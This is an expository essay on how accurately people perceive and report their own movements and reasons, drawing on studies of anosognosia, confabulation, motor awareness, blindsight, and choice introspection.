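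### Patients who deny that they are paralysed

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own illness or impairment. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914 after seeing two patients who seemed not to know that a stroke in the right hemisphere had paralysed their left side (*Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, a 2025 review). *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) gives estimates that 15% to 54% of patients with this kind of paralysis have anosognosia, depending on the test. Anosognosia usually fades within weeks, and a patient may admit the paralysis at one moment and deny it the next.

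Some patients make excuses for not moving a paralysed arm, such as arthritis. Others believe they have moved it. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a description of a woman, CR, who tried to move her paralysed arm when asked and after a few seconds "appeared to be satisfied with her performance".

The leading explanation of CR's satisfaction is that she still plans the movement and predicts its result, but her brain never registers that the arm stayed still, so she mistakes the movement she intended for one she made. Normally, when a person decides to lift an arm, the brain uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like, then compares the prediction with signals from the arm. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010), in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, explain that people's sense of having moved depends mainly on the prediction, and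 that a mismatch normally corrects it. In CR, the comparison mechanism may be damaged, or it may not be getting the signals it needs from the arm.

The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed nearly the opposite, that patients with anosognosia no longer form an intention to move the paralysed limb, so they expect no movement and are not surprised when none happens. This could explain why they don't discover the paralysis, but it explains less easily why someone who never intended to move would believe that she had moved.

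In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012) tested whether patients who are unaware of their paralysis still intend to move the paralysed hand. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. The researchers asked blindfolded participants to draw lines with the right hand and circles with the left. Three patients with anosognosia and a completely paralysed left arm drew ovals with their right hands, much like those of ten healthy people who moved both hands. The effect did not appear in five patients who were just as paralysed but knew it, or in two who could move the left hand but tended not to use it.

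Three patients is a small number, but the result is hard to explain unless they were planning the circles. It also suggests that they were not just saying they could move. Other evidence fits Heilman's theory better. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a study of four epilepsy patients in whom doctors caused temporary anosognosia by injecting a sedative before surgery. Three became more aware of the paralysis when they tried to move, and the fourth did after also looking at the arm. If intending to move were enough to create a false sense of movement, trying should not have helped. Anosognosia probably has several causes, and Beccherle and colleagues report general agreement that it results from damage to a network of brain areas.

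Both theories also fail to explain why a patient can lose awareness of his paralysis soon after discovering it. A 27-year-old man who had been unaware of his paralysis for more than a year tried to lift his arm and said, "oh, dear me, it's not moving", but his awareness soon faded again. The comparison between intended and actual movement could explain only what he felt during the attempt.

### Producing a false thought and failing to reject it

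Hirstein similarly objects that Gazzaniga's interpreter could produce the chicken shed story, but something else must explain why the patient doesn't see that the story is unfounded. In his 2005 book *Brain Fiction*, Hirstein proposes that confabulation requires two errors. Langdon, in *Confabulation and delusion*, summarises them as a "knowledge error", which leads the person to produce an ill-founded claim, and a "checking error", which is a failure to reject that claim. Hirstein links the checking to the orbitofrontal cortex.

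The account fits Henry's case well. Memory damage made him think he had been married for only four months, and a healthy checking process would have rejected that figure when someone mentioned his four children. Schnider's filter could explain why Henry mistook an early stage of his marriage for the present, but not why he then claimed that his children were adopted.

Hirstein also looked for the source of confabulators' confidence in an experiment with two split-brain patients. He or a colleague held up an object either on the patient's left, where only the right hemisphere could see it, or behind the patient's head, and asked what it was. The measure of confabulation was:

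wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + "don't know" answers)

The two patients were roughly twice as likely to confabulate when the right hemisphere could see the object. Hirstein suggests that the right hemisphere sent the left a feeling of knowing the answer without the answer. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two patients, who may instead have received enough partial information to encourage a guess.

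Neil Levy (2005), reviewing *Brain Fiction*, thinks the theory has "a stage too many". Many confabulations are plausible enough for a stranger to believe, so Levy sees no reason to think that the process producing them is faulty. In his example, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome takes a doctor's white coat for a baker's apron and says he is visiting a friend who is a baker. This may be ordinary reasoning by someone who has lost the information he needs. Levy also doubts that a checking process could fail on one topic alone. Some people with anosognosia reason well about everything else, and their claim to have two working arms conflicts with so much of their day that general good sense ought to show them that it is false.

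Researchers disagree about whether patients like these and the shopper who praised the knit confabulate for the same reason. Hirstein thinks both errors occur in healthy people too. Levy considers the cases too varied for a single explanation, and Bortolotti and Cox, in *'Faultless' ignorance*, argue that the impairments behind confabulation probably have different bases in the brain. Results from Nahum and colleagues also count against a single explanation, since even among amnesic patients, tests that predicted one form of confabulation often failed to predict another. According to Schnider, experimenters can make healthy people produce false details by pressing them to remember more, but deep confusion about present reality occurs only after brain damage.

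The patient with the imaginary baker was wrong about where he was, and nothing in the stocking study suggests that shoppers with intact brains make that mistake. The two groups could still share a general drive to find explanations.

### Harmless and disabling errors

The dentist's case is almost the reverse of the shopper's. If someone had stopped him at the door and asked why he was leaving, he could have said he thought patients were waiting for him. That belief did make him leave, so he would have correctly reported the cause of his action. But he was wrong about his situation and, unlike the shopper, needed someone to bring him back.

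Errors about ability cause similar harm. Hirstein describes an experiment in which the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran offered patients with anosognosia a choice between screwing in a light bulb for $5 and tying a shoelace for $10. They all chose the shoelace, which takes two hands, and failed. Patients with the same paralysis who knew about it chose the bulb. According to Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, patients with anosognosia also have a poorer prognosis than others with similar paralysis, although differences in the extent of brain damage may partly explain this.

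Schnider's follow-up suggests that the dentist's mistaken beliefs, and not just his poor memory, contributed a great deal to his trouble. Six of the eight patients still had amnesia years later, but five of those six were living independently. Most of them did not do well at work, so memory mattered too.

What patients say can also be a bad guide to what they will do. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou note that some people with anosognosia admit that they are paralysed and then try to walk, while others deny it and stay in bed. The first group is in more danger of falling, even though their account is more accurate. Nahum and colleagues mention rare patients who fail the filter tests and behave as if they weren't in hospital, but don't confabulate because they hardly speak. In all these cases, the harm depends on the information that guides the patients' actions, whether or not it matches what they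 say.

Many of these patients still act sensibly given what they believe. It makes sense for a woman who expects guests to prepare dinner, and for a man with a meeting to look for his taxi. Schnider therefore advises hospital staff not to correct such beliefs constantly. The tax accountant wouldn't accept that he was in hospital with brain damage, but would more readily accept that his meeting had been postponed.

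## Accurate movement with inaccurate awareness of it

A patient with anosognosia may believe that a paralysed arm has moved, but healthy people can also be wrong about how their arm is moving, even when it is doing exactly what they need it to. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked people to draw lines straight ahead of them on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed a line from a computer screen in its place. This line matched the path of the stylus on some trials, but on others the computer tilted it to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, so people had to steer the hand the opposite way to make the line look straight.

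People did so consistently. But when asked afterwards which way their hand had gone, they grossly underestimated how far it had veered. Nine named the wrong side, and only four named the right one. Angles are hard to put into words, so spoken answers might have hidden some of what people felt. In a second session they closed their eyes and drew the direction instead, and again did poorly.

The tablet records where each hand went, so experimenters can compare every report with the actual movement. Unlike the shoppers in the stocking study, these people knew the reason for their action, which was to draw a straight line, but were unaware of how their hands had moved.

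*Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) reviews several similar findings. When a target jumped by a few degrees while people's eyes were moving, they redirected their reach without noticing the jump. In another experiment, people became aware of a jump more than 200 milliseconds after their hand had begun to correct for it. People have also moved a robotic arm that controlled a second one, which stroked their palm with foam. The experimenters secretly delayed the stroke by up to 300 milliseconds. Longer delays made the foam feel more ticklish, but nobody noticed any delay.

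### How large an error people miss

People do notice large distortions. In a tracking task described in *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, participants noticed when the display was rotated by 60 degrees. They could not tell a display rotated by 20 degrees from a normal one, although the rotation changed how they moved. Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026) measured the limit more finely in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*. Participants guided a cursor to a target with a joystick or by leaning their whole body, while the computer deflected the cursor by up to 30 degrees. On average, they accepted the cursor's path as their own half the time at deflections of about 27 degrees for the hand and 22 degrees for the body. Most earlier studies had found limits between 6.5 and 15 degrees.

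Individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 degrees for the hand. People who missed large deflections with the joystick also tended to miss them when leaning (correlation of 0.71), which suggests they judge both kinds of movement in much the same way.

People's reports still contain some information about the hidden hand. Evans, Taylor and Landy (2025), in *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence*, had 20 people reach for a target while a cursor swung slowly from one side of it to the other over many trials. The participants knew they could not control the cursor's direction and should ignore it, but their hands still drifted the opposite way. When they indicated where they thought their hand was, 16 gave answers that swung in the same rhythm, but in three of those 16 the answers followed the cursor instead of the hand. The remaining four participants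 reported a position close to the target throughout.

The participants also marked a range around each answer and earned points if it contained the hand's true direction, with more points for a narrower range. Only 27% of the ranges contained the true direction. People seem to judge the position of an unseen hand by combining what they feel, what they see and where they meant to move it, and they trust the result too much.

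### How the brain corrects a movement

If the brain guided movement only by sensory feedback, it would always be using old information. *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* puts the delay in using sight to correct a movement at about 100 to 300 milliseconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 7.5 centimetres in 150 milliseconds. *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* explains that relying on delayed signals also tends to make a movement swing back and forth. The same problem occurs when someone adjusts a shower that responds slowly, and the water goes from too cold to too hot and back again.

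According to the theory that Blakemore and her colleagues use, the brain compensates for the delay in sensory feedback with the same kind of prediction that may mislead patients with anosognosia. An "inverse model" computes the command that should produce the desired movement, and a "forward model" predicts the result from a copy of that command, called an efference copy. The brain can then estimate where the limb is before the feedback arrives, and later correct the movement if the feedback doesn't match the prediction.

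Here is a simplified version of the loop for the tilted line. All directions are in degrees from straight ahead, with the right positive and the left negative. The letter *c* stands for the direction in which the brain sends the hand, and *r* for its current estimate of how far the display tilts the line:

predicted direction of the line: *p* = *c* + *r*

error: *e* = seen direction − *p*

new estimate of the tilt: *r* + *k* × *e*

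next command: *c* = target direction − new estimate of the tilt

The number *k* sets how much of the error the brain corrects at once. As an invented example, suppose the target is straight ahead, the computer tilts the line 10 degrees to the right, *k* is 0.5, and the brain at first expects no tilt.

| Pass | Command to the hand (*c*) | Predicted line (*p*) | Seen line | Error (*e*) | New estimate of the tilt |
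|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the next pass the hand heads 8.75 degrees to the left and the line tilts only 1.25 degrees to the right. The brain now estimates the distortion almost correctly and sends the hand in nearly the right direction. This version leaves out that a real brain must also match each delayed signal to the prediction it made for that moment.

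The predicted line stays at zero because on every pass the brain picks the command it expects to make the line look straight. This may explain why people feel that their hand went straight. Blakemore and her colleagues suggest that when a movement succeeds, people are normally aware of their goal and the predicted result, but not of their motor commands, the small corrections to them, or most of the feedback. They present this as speculation, and it doesn't explain everything Fourneret and Jeannerod found. Someone who reported only the prediction would say that their hand had gone straight, but nine people said that theirs had veered to the wrong side.

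The same theory offers an explanation of when people disown a movement and when they make up a reason for it. In patients with an "anarchic hand", one hand grabs at objects against their will. They still know what they intended, so they notice the mismatch and complain about it. Some patients with frontal brain damage also use whatever objects they see, but experience these actions as intended. When asked why, such a patient may say that he thought the examiner wanted him to do it. Blakemore and her colleagues propose that he wasn't aware of any goal until he had acted. Without an earlier intention to compare with the action, he has no sign that his explanation is wrong.

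In *Agents' awareness of visuo-motor incongruency determines changes in haptic sensitivity*, Kloss and Kunde (2026) had people trace circles with a hidden pen. Partway through some trials, the computer began to magnify the movement on the screen by up to 72.5%, so people had to draw a smaller circle to keep the one on the screen the same size. They did this even when they failed to notice the change. The researchers also applied a barely perceptible vibration to the moving hand. People became more sensitive to the vibration only when they had noticed the change.

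Kloss and Kunde conclude that the brain amplifies touch signals once a person realises that the hand and the screen don't match. Alternatively, people may have noticed the change more often on trials when they were already paying attention to their hand. Either way, people can adjust their hand well while getting little conscious information from it.

### Doubts about an error people deny

People who say they noticed nothing may still have had an inkling. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, tested this with 31 people who steered a cursor with a joystick in a brain scanner. The computer deflected the cursor on 79% of trials, by an average of about 20 degrees. After each movement, people said whether the cursor had been deflected and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They reported 67% of the deflections, but they also corrected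 for the ones they didn't report, so the cursor still ended on the target.

A person with no information at all about a missed deflection should be just as confident in saying "no" as on a trial without one. In fact average confidence was 3.69 after missed deflections and 4.63 after ordinary trials. The further the cursor had strayed, the less sure people were that nothing had happened. The researchers summarised this with a ratio:

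M-ratio = sensitivity implied by the confidence ratings ÷ sensitivity of the yes-or-no answers

A ratio of 1 means that people's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers. The ratio was 0.99 when people reported a deflection and 0.96 when they reported no deflection. The published version of the study, *Preserved Metacognition for Undetected Visuomotor Deviations* (Pereira, 2023), therefore challenges the idea that people barely monitor their own movements.

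The participants leaned towards saying "no", so they probably half noticed some of the deflections they didn't report, as with covert detections in choice-blindness experiments. They also seem to have used more than what they saw. They caught 67% of the deflections, but would have caught about 42%, with the same rate of false alarms, if they had relied only on how far the cursor strayed from its path. The extra information may have come from feeling themselves make a correction.

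These results conflict less with Fourneret and Jeannerod's than they might seem to. Pereira and his colleagues used much larger deflections and asked whether anything had been wrong, while Fourneret and Jeannerod asked where the hand had gone. A driver may likewise sense that the car is pulling to one side without knowing how far she has turned the wheel to keep it straight.

### The patient who could post a card

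Carbon monoxide poisoning left a patient known as D.F. unable to recognise shapes, objects or faces by sight. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes how researchers showed her a slot, set at random angles, in an upright disc. Her descriptions of the slot's angle had little or no connection with the real one, but she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through it from arm's length when asked. Video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it left its starting position.

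D.F. also failed when she tried to match the angle of the slot with a card in her hand, without reaching towards it, so her trouble was not just with words. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, explain the difference between matching and reaching by proposing that the brain processes visual information along two routes. A lower, "ventral" route builds what a person consciously sees, and an upper, "dorsal" route guides movements. D.F.'s damage was mainly to the ventral route. Patients with optic ataxia, who usually have damage to the dorsal route, show the opposite pattern. According to *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions*, they can fluently describe what they see but have severe difficulty acting on it.

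The psychologist Thomas Schenk objected that the tests gave D.F. more information when she acted than when she reported. She touched the object at the end of every grasp, so she learned whether she had judged its size correctly. Schenk found that when her fingers closed on empty space, in an experiment with a mirror, she no longer fitted her grip to the object's size. *A Common Representation of Spatial Features Drives Action and Perception*, which doubts that action and perception rely on separate information, calls this a serious problem for comparisons between grasping a solid object and reporting its size.

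Defenders of the two routes reply that removing the object also changes the task. Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, found that people's grasps became more like pretend ones when there was nothing to touch. Researchers think pretend grasps depend on different brain areas from real ones, so D.F. may have failed Schenk's test because it required the ventral route she had lost.

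Touch is an even less likely explanation for her accuracy with the slot. She turned her hand correctly before it had touched anything, and because the angles were random, she could not have predicted the next one from earlier attempts. Touch may well have kept her movements accurate over many attempts, but she must have got the angle from sight each time.

### Blindsight and cautious reporting

Damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind in part or all of their field of view. Some of them can still respond to things they say they can't see, an ability called blindsight. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early experiments in which a patient known as D.B. guessed where a light had flashed in his blind area. He was only slightly accurate when he moved his eyes to the place, but he did very well when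 he reached for it with a finger, especially if the light was large. He could also tell an X from an O much more often than expected by chance.

A patient known as T.N. lost the visual cortex on both sides of his brain in two strokes and became clinically blind across his whole field of view. *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008) reports that he walked the length of a long corridor where researchers had placed barriers, and a video shows him skilfully avoiding them. CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly* notes that he could in theory have used echoes to locate the barriers, though this is very unlikely because the experiment was silent.

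The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight do see consciously, but so faintly and strangely that they are reluctant to call it seeing. Another invented example shows how large a gap caution can produce between detecting flashes and reporting them. Suppose that every flash and every blank trial causes a signal in the patient's brain, that the signals vary randomly, and that flashes cause signals one standard deviation stronger on average. If asked which of two moments contained the flash, the patient would be right 76% of the time by picking the one with the stronger signal. If the patient says "I saw it" only when a signal is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average for a blank, the same signals would lead the patient to deny seeing 93% of the flashes.

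Some patients behave as this argument predicts. *The nature of blindsight*, a review of the debate, notes that some do better when asked whether they were "aware" of something than when asked whether they "saw" it. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) found the usual signs of blindsight in a patient known as G.R., but a further experiment suggested that she had severely degraded conscious vision. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) found that the vision of another patient, S.L., could look either unconscious or merely degraded, depending on the scale she used to report it.

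But caution doesn't easily explain all the evidence. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* lists ways in which blindsight behaves differently from weak ordinary sight. For certain stimuli, patients do better on their blind side than on their normal one. When the task is to avoid the response a stimulus would normally prompt, they do worse on the blind side as its contrast rises, as if a stronger stimulus were harder to resist. Cases may also differ, since some patients have surviving islands of visual cortex and others, like T.N., have none that work.

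The dispute matters a great deal to theories of consciousness, but less to the question of how well people can report on what guides them. D.B. may have had a faint experience of the light that his denials understated, as Phillips argues, or he may have had no experience to report. Either way, he pointed to the light, and anyone who relied on what he said would have underestimated what he could do.

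### What the hand cannot do without

Blindsight and the card-posting experiments mainly concern information about the outside world, such as the angle of a slot. To act on that information, a person also needs some representation of their own body. D.F. could not have turned her hand by the right amount unless her brain had kept track of the hand's current angle.

*Accurate Reaching after Active But Not Passive Movements of the Hand* (Coslett, Buxbaum and Schwoebel, 2008) describes a patient, J.D., who had lost much of her sense of where her limbs were but could still reach accurately for a target without seeing her hand. She was also accurate when she first moved her unseen hand to a landmark and then reached from there to the target. When her hand had instead been moved to the landmark passively, her reaching was severely impaired. She had given no command for that movement, so her brain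 had no copy of one from which to work out where her hand was. She is only one patient, but the theory of forward models predicts this contrast.

Good movement therefore depends on a good control model, the running estimate of the body that guides action. The people who drew straight lines with a veering hand had one, because otherwise their lines would have been crooked. Their reports of what the hand had done were inaccurate, but this did not affect their drawing because the task did not require accurate reports. Their mistake is evidence that a person can act well without being able to describe the action, but not that a person can act well without any accurate representation of themselves.

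## When people report their reasons accurately

The people who drew a straight line with a hidden hand unsurprisingly misreported what the hand did, since they could see only the line. By contrast, someone choosing between two flats from their listings can see the rent and the number of bedrooms, and the choice probably depends on them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people can explain such choices. Their five studies, with 1,144 people in the United States, are the strongest recent evidence that causal self-reports can be accurate. Of these participants, 723 chose between homes or films, and the other 421 were observers who tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

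### Comparing stated weights with choices

Each chooser saw 100 pairs of either rental homes or films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. People had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to describe it later. People in the film study also had to watch the trailer of one of the films they picked, so their choices had a small real consequence.

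The researchers then estimated from the choices how much each attribute had mattered. In the standard model, a person multiplies an option's score on each attribute by a weight and adds up the results:

value of an option = sum of (weight of each attribute × score on that attribute)

Here is an invented example with three attributes. A woman chooses between homes A and B.

| | Home A | Home B | Weight fitted to her choices | Weight she states |
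|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Quiet | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the fitted weights, A is worth 0.72 + 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.96 and B is worth 0.32 + 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.72. People do not always pick the option they value more, so the model turns the difference into a probability:

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*t* × (value of A − value of B)))

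The number *t* measures how consistently she picks the better option. If *t* is 5, she has a 77% chance of choosing A. If the weights for size and kitchen were swapped, the chance would be 11%. Choosing A is therefore evidence for the first set of weights, and a computer searches for the set that best fits all 100 choices.

Afterwards she says how much she cared about each attribute. She is right about size and quiet but overstates how much the kitchen mattered, and the correlation between her stated and fitted weights is 0.84. So a person can be wrong about which of two lesser attributes mattered more even when the correlation is fairly high.

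Morris and colleagues also looked for three shortcuts that people take: basing the choice on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters to them, and noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Combining these shortcuts where possible, and adding the full weighing described above, gives six possible rules.

A person's choices can reveal which rule they use. Suppose the woman compares two homes with equally good kitchens. Home C is slightly larger than D (0.6 against 0.5) but much noisier (0.1 against 0.9 for quiet). Leaving out the kitchens, full weighing gives C 0.52 and D 0.76, so she should usually choose D. If she notes only which home is better on each attribute, C scores 0.8 for size and D scores 0.4 for quiet, so she should usually choose C. The researchers fitted all six rules to each person's choices, penalising the more flexible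 rules, and compared the result with what the person said about which shortcuts they had used.

### How accurate the reports were

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
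| Choosers who described the whole rule correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Observers' average correlation | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. People who relied on one attribute could score a perfect correlation by naming it, but the table shows that leaving them out lowers the averages only a little. People might also have scored well mainly by knowing which attributes they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues counted only the three attributes that mattered most to each person, the averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. People therefore knew a good deal about the relative importance of their main reasons, though much less for films than for homes.

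They were worse at describing the rule. Their answers were fully correct two to three times as often as the 17% expected from guessing, but most people still got at least one shortcut wrong. The fitting procedure also makes mistakes, but in simulations it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of artificial choosers, so its errors probably explain only some of people's apparent mistakes. Some people may also have changed their rule partway through, which the models did not allow for.

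Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Tests of attention and reasoning, and questionnaires about how much people reflect on themselves, did not reliably predict who would be accurate. People who feel they have great insight into their choices are apparently no more likely to be right about them.

Morris and colleagues also described the home experiment to 147 decision researchers and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts expected a correlation of 0.44 between stated and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty did worst, with an average prediction of 0.32. The experts underestimated how well people knew what mattered to them, but their average prediction for the whole rule, 36%, was almost exactly right.

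### Choosers against paid observers

In the 1970s version of the observer comparison, observers answered general questions about what influences people. Morris and colleagues instead assigned each observer to one chooser and showed the observer all 100 pairs and the choice made in each. The observer then answered the same questions on the chooser's behalf. Only observers earned more money for more accurate answers.

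Choosers still did better than observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, and their stated weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes and five times as much for films. They were also 24% to 35% more likely to describe the whole rule correctly, although this advantage only just reached statistical significance. These choosers were aware of at least some of what had influenced them, even by Nisbett and Wilson's strict standard, which requires a person's report to be more accurate than an observer's.

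Observers reached a correlation of 0.63 for homes just by watching the choosers. The choosers had watched themselves too, so some of their accuracy may have come the same way. Their advantage over observers could come from introspection or from knowing their own history. For example, a woman who has always hated small homes might say that size mattered because she already knows this about herself.

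Morris and colleagues doubt that such private history explains much. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled the chooser in age, sex and other respects were no better at explaining the choices, though they should have been if people were applying theories shared by others like them. But demographic similarity is a crude measure, since two women of the same age and income can feel very differently about small homes. The researchers accept that they have not ruled out private history as an explanation.

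They suggest that a better test would be to change how people choose in a way nobody would expect and see whether those people can report the change. Subtle visual cues are known to shift choices of this kind. If people could say how a cue had changed their weights, neither their history nor a general theory would easily explain their accuracy.

### Why earlier studies found less accuracy

Many earlier studies also compared the weights people stated with weights estimated from their judgements, and most found a poorer match. Morris and colleagues think one reason is that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone weighed all the attributes in full. Only 40% of the people in Morris and colleagues' own studies did.

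Assuming that people weigh every feature can make a correct report look wrong. Suppose a man always chooses the home with the lower rent. If the cheaper homes in the experiment tended to have slightly worse kitchens, a model that includes every feature may give kitchens some weight in his choices. When he truthfully says that he considered only the rent, the researcher counts his report as inaccurate. Fitting a separate decision rule to each person avoids some of these errors. But the new studies also had larger and more varied samples than most of the old ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the modelling.

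Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) make nearly the opposite criticism of older studies in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*. They argue that making more than 100 choices tires people and pushes them towards simple rules they would not normally use. Morris and colleagues asked for 100 choices, and half of their participants who were choosing homes used a single attribute. Simple rules are easier to describe, so a long experiment may make people look more self-aware than they are in ordinary life. The high correlations among people who used several attributes partly reduce this worry.

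In their own first study, Cash and Oppenheimer asked 239 people to make just 14 choices, each among three homes that varied on six attributes, and then to say what percentage of their decision had depended on each attribute. For a typical attribute, the correlation between people's stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.54. The 0.80 from Morris and colleagues measures something different, because they compared the attributes within each person. If nearly everybody cares more about price than about the garden, and everybody knows this, each person can get a high correlation by stating the common view. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people with one another, testing whether those who said they cared unusually much about price really did. A shared theory cannot produce this kind of correlation, so 0.54 is better evidence of individual self-knowledge than it first appears.

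The same people made a fresh set of choices a day or two later. Weights estimated from their first choices correctly predicted 84% of the new ones, and the weights they had stated did almost as well, at 82%. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. The predictions from stated weights also relied partly on people's choices, because the researchers used those choices to work out which sizes or commuting times people preferred.

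### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Morris and colleagues asked for explanations only after the last choice. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that the accuracy of such explanations depends heavily on when and how people are asked. People can report information they attended to, as long as it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it from long-term memory. Somebody multiplying 17 by 45 in her head might be able to report that she got 315 from 7 times 45 and then 765 as the total, while somebody adding 3 and 4 just remembers the answer and has no steps to report. Practice can also make steps automatic, so that they no longer pass through short-term memory and people can't report them.

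Ericsson and Simon therefore distinguish thinking aloud from explaining. A person who thinks aloud says what is passing through her mind while she works, which should slow her down a little without changing how she solves the problem. If an experimenter asks her to explain what she is doing, she has to come up with more than what is already on her mind, and this may change her thinking. A general question after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", invites her to infer what she must have done.

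Ericsson and Simon apply the same reasoning to Nisbett and Wilson's studies. They argue that some of the questions came too late and that people could answer others without consulting their memory. They also point out a neglected detail of Maier's experiment with the two cords. The people who failed to mention his hint said the solution came to them in a single step, and everyone who described more than one step did mention it.

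This theory could become as hard to test as Nisbett and Wilson's claim about mental processes, because its defenders can always say that people never attended to whatever they failed to report. Ericsson and Simon concede that the studies contain little evidence about what people had attended to. They have firmer evidence from experiments in which people state a rule as they go. In one, people sorted cards into two piles and got about 72% right, but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time. Guessing could explain why they seemed to know more than they could say, since someone who knows the answer for 44% of the cards and guesses the rest will also get 72% right (44 + 56 ÷ 2). When other researchers repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials, although they may simply have been following the rule they had just stated.

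*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) tested whether thinking aloud changes performance. The study gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Compared with working silently, thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students had to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers. It made no significant difference to accuracy on anagrams or visual pattern puzzles. Theory had suggested that thinking aloud would not affect performance on the gambles but might affect it on the puzzles, because people must translate pictures into words. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot rely on theory to predict these effects and should always include a silent group.

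Russo and colleagues also asked students for reports immediately after each problem. Students who could see only their own answer made 25% to 74% fewer statements than when thinking aloud, depending on the task, which suggests that they quickly forgot a lot. When students doing addition could see the problem again, they made more statements afterwards (13.3 on average) than while solving it (10.1). Russo and colleagues suspect that these students were reconstructing steps instead of remembering them. Some of the additional statements could still be true, because someone busy adding may not have time to mention every step.

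A much larger experiment found less disruption. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 640 people thought aloud while trying to combine four numbers to make 24, and 60 others tried without instructions to talk. On the same problems, the first group solved 49% and the second 53%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to an average of two minutes and did not noticeably change which problems people found hard. The paper also cites a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. In 1,240 of the 6,400 recorded attempts, however, people said nothing relevant to the problem.

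What people say while deciding can also help predict their choices. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) recorded 72 people talking through their reasoning before choosing between gambles. A language model wrote mathematical models of how each person chose, using either the person's choices alone or both choices and words. On average, the models based on both better predicted choices that the language model had not seen, though only for 60% of the people. At least some people had revealed something about how they decided that their choices alone did not show. But talking changed how Russo and colleagues' students chose between gambles, so these people may have accurately described a more careful process than they would have used in silence.

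### When to expect an accurate report

Participants in the home and film studies could see every reason they might later give. They compared the options deliberately and repeatedly, then answered questions about the same nine attributes. Shoppers in the stocking study could also see each pair's position, so visibility alone is not enough for an accurate report. People must also treat what they see as a reason for their choice, and hardly anyone treats position as one.

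One person can be right about the first kind of influence and wrong about the second. Morris and colleagues randomized which side each home appeared on, so that a preference for one side would not distort the weights, and they did not ask participants about such a preference. A participant could have reported all nine weights correctly without knowing that she tended to favour the home on the right. High accuracy about the listed attributes is therefore compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people overlook the effect of position.

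Many everyday judgements fall between these cases. The women who judged a job applicant in 1977 were right about what affected their ratings of her intelligence but not about what made them like her. They may have inferred her intelligence deliberately from her academic record, while their liking for her probably arose without deliberation. Choices about people also involve motives that choices about kitchens do not. Morris and colleagues warn that people may prefer not to know about their social biases, or may know about them and not report them.

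Skill can make people's reports of their reasons worse. Ericsson and Simon note that people thinking aloud often leave out the information that leads them straight to the right action, and that researchers have observed something similar in chess grandmasters. A beginner who works out a move step by step may be able to describe every step, while a grandmaster who recognises the position has fewer steps to describe, despite playing better.

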